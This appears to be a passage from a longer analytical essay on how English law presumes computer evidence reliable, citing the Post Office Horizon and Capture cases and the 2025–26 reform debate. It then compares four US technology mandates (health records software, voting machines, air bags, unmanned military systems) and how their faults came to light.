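Convictions from before April 2000 offer a rough test of section 69. In the 1990s some branches used an earlier accounting program called Capture, which ran on separate computers. The Labour peer Lord Beamish says it was also faulty. He told the Lords in March 2026 that there were probably fewer than 30 Capture cases, and that the first was on its way to the Court of Appeal (Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). He had earlier described a Northumberland postmistress whom the Post Office prosecuted in 1998 and whose conviction was overturned in early 2026. Section 69 was in force during that prosecution and evidently didn't prevent the conviction.

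These cases show that section 69 didn't guarantee protection, but they can't show how much it gave. Far fewer branches used Capture than Horizon, so the smaller number of convictions is weak evidence of the section's effect. The defendants' lawyers may also never have asked for proof that the computer worked.

For years after the repeal of section 69, Fujitsu staff who produced Horizon data for prosecutions included a standard paragraph in their witness statements, copied almost word for word from the section. In it they stated that, to the best of their knowledge, the system had been operating properly at all material times. A Fujitsu witness used the same paragraph in the 2019 trial, and the judge identified it as standard company wording. The Post Office was therefore still getting the assurance that section 69 had required, from people who either didn't know about the faults or didn't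 mention them.

The test in section 69 was also poorly suited to software. *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* argues that neither the section nor the presumption reflects how software behaves. A large program always contains errors, and it may work correctly in thousands of branches while going wrong in one. An honest witness who had only seen it working could have satisfied section 69 as the courts applied it. The section would probably have prevented some convictions, mainly where a well-prepared defence lawyer cross-examined the witness, but it would not reliably have exposed the faults. A duty to produce the known error log would have been much more likely to expose them, because Fujitsu had already recorded many of them.

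### The objection about routine evidence

In January 2025 the government asked for views on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summed up the presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. Baroness Kidron, who had already tried to change the law through another bill, called the request for views a "backward step", according to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*.

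The ministry proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud detection programs. It would exclude material that a device "merely" captures or records, and its examples include text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts. The breathalyser is an odd example, because it calculates its result with software. Drivers such as Bhusal, who could not get a download of the machine's memory, would gain nothing from the reform. The practical reason for excluding breathalysers may be to spare police many challenges to machines that the Home Office has already tested. Proposed US Rule 707 raises a similar difficulty over which instruments count as simple.

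Respondents disagreed about what should replace the presumption. *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025) argues that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated and that the burden should be on the prosecution. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, wanted prosecutors to demonstrate reliability through assurance, regular review and disclosure of the technical standards a system meets. One thorough examination could then serve hundreds of trials. But general assurance can miss a fault that affects a few branches, so a defendant would still need the error records for their own case.

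The main objection to reform is that almost every prosecution now involves a computer. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, agreed that the presumption can be an "enormous obstacle" for defendants. But she warned that the proposal could bring the criminal courts "to a standstill", because prosecutors would have to prove the reliability of text messages, emails, medical records and printouts from the driver licensing agency. Ministers in this government and the last had made much the same argument. Kidron replied that the prevalence of computer evidence makes it more important that the law does not place it beyond question.

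The minister's objection is strong against section 69 in its old form. Courts coped with the section until 2000, but few cases then turned on thousands of phone messages. It is much weaker against the version that Chakrabarti brought back in March. That amendment would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence in any of three situations:

- nobody challenged it;
- in the court's view, nobody reasonably could;
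- the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

Most messages and licence records would be admitted under the first or second condition, so prosecutors would need to prove reliability only where there was a real dispute. *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025), from CILEX, the professional body for chartered legal executives, also predicts that lawyers would soon settle on a standard way to prove reliability and that the burden would shrink over time.

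The amendment left the courts to decide what makes a challenge reasonable. If a court required defendants to name a specific fault, those without access to the logs would be in the same position as before. If it accepted any doubt at all, defence lawyers could use stock objections like those in the two drink-driving cases. Kidron asked how defendants could make their case without proper access to the system, and that access may matter more than the wording of the presumption.

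In the same debate, Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister describing the rules in other countries. According to the letter, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating digital evidence. Arbuthnot noted that criminal justice in those countries has continued to function. This is some evidence that a similar rule would not bring English courts to a standstill, but French and German judges play a larger part in gathering evidence, so the same rule might be more of a burden in England.

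### The position in late 2026

Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment on 10 March 2026. Arbuthnot had met the minister and believed she meant to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts conduct cases. Chakrabarti said the detail of those rules and of new CPS guidance would be decisive. Court rules could require earlier disclosure of error logs, which would address the worst failure in the Horizon cases, but they would leave the presumption in place.

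No such change had appeared by the autumn. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the parts on expert evidence and hearsay. In early September, almost 17 months after the deadline for replies, the ministry's web page still gave no outcome for the call for evidence. The Starmer government, which had issued the call, left office during 2026, so any reform now depends on its successor.

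The Post Office was meanwhile opposing the first Capture appeal. Flinders (2026), in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reports that in June an influential group told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe. The defendant in the first appeal has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

Defence lawyers can now cite Horizon whenever a prosecutor relies on computer evidence, and judges are likely to listen more carefully than they did in 2010. But faults in one accounting system are not evidence that a different program failed in a particular case. A defendant challenging the output of a new AI tool would still need the tool's test results and error records, which the company that made it would usually hold.

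## Four technology mandates and how their failures came to light

The Post Office installed Horizon in its own branches, but a government can spread a technology much further by requiring it or making it expensive to go without. The United States has done this with medical records software, voting machines and air bags, and tried to do it with unmanned military systems. Each mandate put at least part of the burden of justification on people who wanted to keep the older way, and each technology later turned out to have serious faults.

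### Cases that people remember because they failed

These four cases are well known partly because something went wrong, which makes them a poor guide to how often mandates fail. Suppose a government issues 100 technology mandates, 20 of the technologies have a serious fault, and ten of those faults become public. One in five mandates has then failed, and half of the faults have stayed hidden. But someone who looked only at four of the ten public cases would conclude that mandates always fail and that somebody always notices.

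Successful mandates attract much less attention than failed ones. In 2007 US regulators required electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, in all new cars by the 2012 model year. Carmakers had been fitting it voluntarily since the 1990s, so researchers could compare cars with and without it, and they found far fewer fatal single-vehicle crashes among those with it. No fault on the scale of those described below has come to light. A set of famous failures can also lead readers to underrate the harm of waiting, which leaves fewer identifiable victims. The cases below are mainly useful for showing how a fault got past the tests and who found it.

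### Electronic health records after 2009

In 2008, about 9% of American hospitals had at least a basic electronic records system, by one fairly strict definition. The HITECH Act of 2009 tried to raise that figure with what the law firm Ropes & Gray (2017) calls "financial carrots and sticks". From 2011, Medicare paid extra to hospitals and doctors who adopted certified software and used it in specified ways. From October 2014, it cut payments to hospitals that did not. These hospitals lost a quarter of their yearly increase in Medicare rates at first, then half, then three-quarters. A hospital could apply for a hardship exemption if, for example, it had no adequate internet connection, but not on the grounds that it doubted the software's safety. The act therefore created a refuser's burden, although it did not forbid paper records.

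The payments increased adoption. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) describes a study by Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha that compared eligible hospitals with those the act left out, such as psychiatric hospitals. Among eligible hospitals, adoption rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the incentives and 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among the others, the annual rise went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. If the annual rise would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, the incentives added about 7.8 points a year. That assumption is shaky because psychiatric hospitals have different needs and budgets, but such a large difference is hard to explain without the money. The American Hospital Association (2017) puts the cost of the incentive programme at $27 billion. By 2015, 84% of general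 hospitals had at least a basic electronic records system.

The evidence before the mandate was mixed. Some teaching hospitals that had built their own systems found that ordering drugs by computer prevented errors. But in 2005 doctors at a children's hospital in Pittsburgh reported that the death rate among children transferred there had risen from 2.8% to 6.6% after the hospital installed a commercial ordering system. A Seattle children's hospital that used the same product saw no such rise, which suggests that how a hospital sets up the software matters a great deal. The mandate's test could not detect a poor setup, because an accredited body checked only that the product could perform a list of functions. Nobody had to show that a hospital's installed version caught dangerous orders.

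*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed results from 2,314 hospitals on a voluntary test that does check the installed version. A clinician enters drug orders for invented patients and records whether the software flags them. Almost all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died. The test also includes harmless orders, to catch hospitals whose software flags everything.

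| Average score on the test | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks, such as allergies and interactions between drugs | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks, such as laboratory results and the patient's age | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Allergies alone | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Drugs unsuitable for the patient's illness | 20.4% | 33.2% |

After almost a decade of heavy spending, about a third of the dangerous orders still went through without a warning. Classen and colleagues think hospitals that skipped the test were probably worse, because those that volunteer tend to care more about safety. But the number of hospitals taking the test each year grew from 157 to 1,812, and the newcomers may have started from a lower level and hidden some of the improvement among the others.

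The improvement is still worth having. Classen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which hospitals had four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every five-point increase in their score. Hospitals that score well may also be safer for other reasons, however. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* also links computerised drug ordering to fewer injuries but describes the overall results as mixed.

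The choice of vendor explained only about 10% of the variation in scores. Each of the nine leading products got a perfect score in at least one hospital, so any of them could pass if a hospital set it up well. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* reports that one vendor's drug-alert product scored 94% with everything enabled. Hospitals often switch alerts off because clinicians tire of them, so a lower score may partly reflect a deliberate choice.

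### Software written to pass the test

At least one vendor may not have met even the certification standard. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million to Settle False Claims* describes the government's allegations against eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors. Certified software had to retrieve any drug code from a complete database. According to the government, eClinicalWorks instead typed the 16 codes that the test required directly into its program. The software also allegedly did not reliably check for drug interactions or record orders for scans, and kept an inaccurate log of what users had done. The company settled in 2017, and no court decided whether the allegations were true.

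In the formal models, a flawed product that contains the answers passes every trial, so even a hundred clean trials would provide no evidence that it works. The testers could easily have fixed this by drawing 16 codes at random on the day. A program that knew only the published codes would almost certainly have failed.

Brendan Delaney, a New York City software technician who worked on installing the product in the city's jails, exposed the alleged fraud. He sued under a law that lets private individuals bring claims on the government's behalf, and received about $30 million of the settlement. By the time he filed the suit in 2015, nearly 80% of office-based doctors were using certified records software from various vendors. Customers needed certified software to receive the federal payments, so the mandate made certification more valuable to vendors and gave them a stronger reason to cheat.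 The payments also gave the government its legal claim, since it had paid for software that allegedly did not qualify.

The settlement required eClinicalWorks to hire an independent organisation to review its quality controls for five years. The company also had to tell customers promptly about safety problems, give them updated versions for free, and transfer their data to a competitor without penalty if they asked. Those last two terms matter because a clinic can't easily leave a product that holds all its patients' records.

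In 2016, meanwhile, Congress had required vendors to test certified software in the settings where they sell it, but this requirement concerned data exchange between systems, not whether a hospital's version catches a dangerous order. The government later settled with two more vendors, Greenway Health and NextGen, over similar allegations about certification tests, so the problem probably went beyond one company.

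### Voting machines after the 2002 act

In the 2000 presidential election, Florida officials struggled to interpret half-punched cards. Congress responded with the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which offered states up to $4,000 for each precinct that replaced its punch-card or lever machines. A state that took the money had to finish by November 2004, or certify that it had good cause to wait until 2006. From January 2006, every polling place also needed a machine that people with disabilities could use.

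States could meet most of these requirements with scanners that read paper ballots, and many did. But the act listed electronic machines that record votes directly, usually through a touchscreen, as one way to meet the disability requirement. Many counties then bought touchscreens for all voters. A state that wanted to keep its old equipment had to justify the delay or face a lawsuit. The Justice Department sued New York in 2006 for falling behind, and the state did not fully replace its lever machines until 2010.

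Federal testing started after most of the machines had been bought. The act created the Election Assistance Commission to write standards and oversee laboratories, but its members took office almost a year late. They adopted new guidelines only in December 2005, weeks before the final deadline, and took over the certification of machines in 2007. Until then, vendors chose and paid private laboratories, which tested machines against older voluntary standards and kept their reports confidential. One of these laboratories, Ciber, had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems. In 2006 federal officials temporarily barred it from approving new ones because it could not document that it had carried out all the required tests.

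Outsiders had found faults earlier. In 2003 computer scientists at Johns Hopkins and Rice universities examined source code that Diebold, a leading voting-machine vendor, had left on an open website. They concluded that a voter with a homemade smart card could vote more than once. Diebold replied that the code was outdated and that polling-place procedures would prevent such an attack. Counties kept buying electronic machines of this kind, and by 2006 about 38% of registered voters lived in places that used them.

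### The missing votes in Sarasota

In November 2006, Vern Buchanan beat Christine Jennings by 369 votes in a Florida congressional race. In Sarasota County, which used touchscreens, about 18,000 voters had no recorded vote in that race. These "undervotes" made up roughly 15% of the ballots cast on the machines, compared with 2.5% of the county's paper absentee ballots.

The paper ballots cast by absentee voters made the problem obvious. In-person voters were six times as likely to skip a close race, which was hard to explain by differences between the two groups. If in-person voters had skipped the race at the absentee rate, the machines would have recorded about 15,000 more votes. Jennings would have won if those votes had split 51.5% to 48.5% in her favour.

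Nobody could recover the votes, because the machines produced no paper record that voters had checked. A state audit found no software fault that would explain the gap. Congress's audit office tested the machines further and also found none, though it could not rule one out completely. Political scientists later identified the ballot's layout as a more likely cause. The race appeared at the top of a screen, above the much larger list of candidates for governor, and many voters seem to have missed it. Two other Florida counties had similar undervotes in a different race that shared a screen with the governor's. A test with a few dozen ordinary voters might have revealed the layout problem, which even a thorough inspection of the software would have missed.

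Florida had banned punch cards in 2001, before the federal act, and Sarasota had bought its touchscreens then, so the state's mandate was more directly responsible for the machines than the federal one. Both mandates pressed counties to replace an obviously bad technology quickly, without requiring a paper record that voters could check.

### California's review and the return to paper

In 2007 California's new secretary of state, Debra Bowen, ordered a review of voting machines that the state had already approved. Over about two months, researchers led by the University of California examined the source code and documents of three vendors' systems and broke into all three. They found that in some cases an attacker with access to one machine could spread malicious software through a county's whole system.

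Vendors and election officials objected that the researchers had source code and unlimited access to the machines, which a real attacker wouldn't have. This was a fair criticism of any claim that an attack was likely, and the review found no evidence that anyone had stolen an election. But an approval process that had missed such basic faults could not have given much assurance about subtler ones. Bowen withdrew approval of the machines, then restored it with conditions. One condition, for two of the vendors, generally limited each polling place to one touchscreen, mainly for voters with disabilities.

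On the day of the disputed election, Sarasota's voters also approved a local measure requiring paper ballots. Florida required paper for most voters from 2008, and other states followed over the next decade. By 2024, about 98% of American voters lived in places where each vote left a paper record. The short deadlines had reduced confidence in elections and led many counties to pay for equipment twice within a few years.

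The 2002 act also did a lot of good. The share of ballots with no valid vote for president fell from about 1.9% in 2000 to 1.1% in 2004, so roughly a million more votes counted. Better machines account for part of that drop, and a closely watched election and better voter education probably account for some of the rest. Many blind voters could also vote without help for the first time. Scanned paper ballots with one accessible machine per polling place could have delivered most of these benefits, and many counties had chosen that arrangement from the start.

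### The air bag rule and the State Farm ruling

In 1977 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit "passive restraints", which protect people in a car without their having to do anything. By the 1984 model year, carmakers would have to fit every new car with either air bags or automatic seat belts. The department estimated that the rule would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

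The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's road safety agency, cancelled the rule in 1981, before it took effect. By then carmakers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, mostly a type that owners could detach and leave detached. NHTSA reasoned that it could no longer be sure the rule would save many lives. Insurance companies, which pay for injuries, sued.

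In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against NHTSA, holding that an agency must give a reasoned explanation for removing a rule as well as for imposing one. It rejected the carmakers' argument that removal should need less justification. If the law contained any presumption, the court wrote, it was "against changes in current policy that are not justified by the rulemaking record". This is close to Whately's presumption in favour of whatever already exists, and it protects mandates as well as restrictions.

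All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed to consider an obvious alternative, which was to require air bags if detachable belts were the problem. By five votes to four, the court also found that NHTSA had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. The agency could still drop the rule if it gave adequate reasons. The same duty applies to the recent repeal of the model card requirement for medical software, because that was also a published federal rule. A court would ask whether the regulator had considered the evidence and the obvious alternatives, not whether it had made the best choice.

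The department issued a new rule in 1984 that phased in passive restraints from the 1987 model year. In 1991 Congress went further and required air bags for the driver and front passenger in all new cars by the 1998 model year. The dispute had delayed the first required restraints by about five years, and some people died in crashes they would have survived with a passive restraint.

### The children whom the crash test left out

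Engineers had tested air bags far more thoroughly than anyone tested touchscreens. Companies had run crash tests since the 1960s, and General Motors had sold about 10,000 cars with air bags in the 1970s. But the federal standard required each car to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-an-hour crash into a barrier. Stopping an unbelted man of that size takes a bag that inflates quickly and with great force. Carmakers had warned since the 1970s that such a bag could injure a child sitting close to it, but the required test included no dummy the size of a child or small adult.

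NHTSA's investigators discovered the extent of the harm by examining individual crashes in the 1990s. Children were dying in low-speed collisions that left other people in the car almost unhurt, and their injuries suggested that the air bag was the cause. By late 1996, investigators had identified about 30 such deaths, and tens of millions of vehicles already had air bags. Short drivers who sat close to the steering wheel were also dying. The fault was easier to trace than most software faults because the air bag left physical evidence and nothing else about a minor crash could explain a death.

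Between 1990 and 2008, investigators attributed about 290 deaths to air bags in low-speed crashes. Most of the dead had not been wearing a seat belt properly, and many of the infants killed had been in rear-facing seats directly in front of the bag. NHTSA estimates that frontal air bags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017, or more than 170 for each person they are known to have killed. However, the benefits went mostly to adults. In 1997, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated that a passenger air bag made a child under ten in the front seat about a third more likely to die in a frontal crash. A regulator that looked only at total lives saved would have missed this harm to children.

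In 1997 NHTSA changed its test so that carmakers could use weaker airbags. From 1998 owners could get permission to install an off switch by declaring a specific reason, such as having to carry an infant in the front seat. This waiver put the burden on the person who wanted to refuse the technology. In 2000 NHTSA adopted a new standard, phased in from the 2004 model year, that added tests with dummies representing a small woman, two young children and an infant. Many carmakers met it with sensors that switch the airbag off when a small child is in the seat.

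Nearly 90% of the 290 deaths involved vehicles made before the 1998 model year, so the redesign probably helped a great deal. Parents were also moving their children to the back seat after a public campaign, which explains some of the drop in deaths.

Crash tests on new cars, even with the new dummies, could not detect a fault that developed as the airbags aged. Takata, a Japanese supplier, used a propellant that can break down after years of heat and humidity and make the metal inflator explode. The fragments have killed more than two dozen people in the United States, and regulators eventually recalled about 67 million inflators there. To find the fault, someone had to monitor the airbags for years after sale or age them artificially beforehand.

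### A preference for unmanned military systems

On paper, the preference for unmanned systems was the strictest of the four mandates. The *John Warner National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2007* (2006) required the defense secretary to write a policy that preferred unmanned systems in new acquisition programs. Developing a manned system would require a certification that an unmanned one was "incapable of meeting program requirements". *Senators Love Robots*, a blog post about the Senate committee's draft, describes the preference as forcing the Pentagon to prove why a new weapons system should have a crew.

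"Incapable" is a high standard, since an unmanned system that did the job poorly or at twice the price might still count as capable. But Congress did not specify who would sign the certification, what evidence they would need, or what would happen if they didn't sign. Officials who wanted a manned aircraft could also help write the program's requirements and include one that only a crewed aircraft could meet. The section did not require any test of the unmanned alternative.

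In April 2011 the Pentagon asked Congress to remove the preference. Inside Defense's *DOD Asks Congress To Rethink Law's Preference For Unmanned Systems* (2011) quotes its complaint that the requirement "potentially imposes cost and schedule burdens". The word "potentially" suggests that the burden had been light so far. The article also describes a proposal to let officials consider manned and unmanned systems equally and to end the certification. It is unclear whether Congress agreed to either change. Either way, the Pentagon kept buying aircraft with crews, including the B-21 bomber, for which it chose a builder in 2015.

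### Whether the preference changed what the Pentagon bought

The preference explains little of the large rise in the number of military drones. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2008) reports that the Pentagon had fewer than 50 unmanned aircraft in 2000 and more than 6,000 by May 2008, only 19 months after the act. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2012) lists 7,454 in a later inventory, of which 5,346 were Ravens, small planes that a soldier launches by hand. A Raven rarely replaces a crewed aircraft, so most of the growth had nothing to do with the choice that Congress wanted to influence.

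The Congressional Research Service attributes the growth to better navigation and communications, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and urgent funding that let commanders bypass the usual purchasing process. The preference came with no dedicated money and no deadline for individual programs. The January 2026 memorandum on military AI, by contrast, ties future funding to use. Hospitals responded strongly to a rule that paid them, so money may matter more than how strictly a mandate is worded.

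The wars also meant that new drones often went straight to the field, where troops experimented with them, instead of first competing against each other in trials. The Predator, later the best-known armed drone, had been flying over the Balkans since 1995. In 2001 the Pentagon's test director reported that it was not operationally effective or suitable. The tests had found real weaknesses, including poor reliability and trouble in bad weather. Commanders used it anyway and valued it highly, because it could watch a road for many hours without risking a pilot. A rule that put the burden of proof on adopters and gave the test director a veto might have kept out an aircraft that troops badly wanted.

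Early use of drones also left faults uncorrected. In 2008 and 2009, American forces found recordings of drone video on the laptops of Iraqi militants, who had intercepted the unencrypted signal with software that cost $26. Officials had known about the weakness since the 1990s but had assumed that local enemies wouldn't know how to exploit it. By then the Pentagon had thousands of drones, and adding encryption took years. In its 2008 audit, GAO also found that some drones could not easily exchange data with others, even in the same service. The Pentagon lacked a complete set of measures for judging whether missions succeeded, so nobody could tell how much troops were learning from their experiments.

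Army drones also had a higher accident rate than the Army's other aircraft, according to a 2015 Army review that GAO later cited. Officials blamed this partly on inadequate training. A higher rate is easier to accept when there is no crew on board to be killed, although crashes still cost money and endanger people on the ground. The Pentagon set up a task force in 2007 to coordinate its drone programs but gave it no power to cancel duplicates. GAO recommended putting one office in charge, but the Pentagon declined.

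### Warnings before the spread

In each case, someone had warned of the danger, or a closely related one, before most of the adoption. Carmakers warned about the risk to children, computer scientists about touchscreens, Pittsburgh doctors about ordering software and Pentagon officials about unencrypted video. Although the warnings were not hidden, no rule required promoters of the technology to answer them before it spread.

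Hindsight makes these warnings look more decisive than they were. Critics issue many warnings that prove wrong, and histories of successful technologies rarely mention them. If any warning could have stopped adoption, the country might have gone without air bags. A narrower rule would have required the proponent to test for the specific danger raised in the warning. Tests with a child-sized dummy, a trial ballot for ordinary voters or a few randomly chosen drug codes would have cost far less than the repairs that followed.

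| | Health records | Voting machines | Air bags | Unmanned systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to justify what | Hospitals without certified software lost money unless they proved hardship | States had to replace old machines or show good cause for delay | NHTSA had to explain dropping the rule; later, owners had to give a reason for an off switch | Officials had to certify that an unmanned system could not do the job |
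| Testing first | Certification of functions, not of installed systems | Confidential tests by laboratories that vendors paid | Many crash tests, but the required dummy was an average man | Often little before use in war |
| How the main failure came to light | A technician's lawsuit; a voluntary safety test | Comparison with paper ballots; California's review | Investigations of low-speed crashes | Video on captured laptops; audits and accident records |
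| Spread by then | Nearly 80% of office doctors by 2015 | About 38% of registered voters | Tens of millions of vehicles | Thousands of aircraft |
| What changed | Outside oversight of one vendor; tests of data exchange in real settings | Return to paper records; federal certification | Weaker bags, sensors and tests with smaller dummies | Encryption and a coordinating task force |
| Main benefit | More warnings about dangerous drug orders | About a million more valid votes in 2004, partly because of new machines | More than 50,000 lives saved by 2017 | Long surveillance without risk to a pilot |
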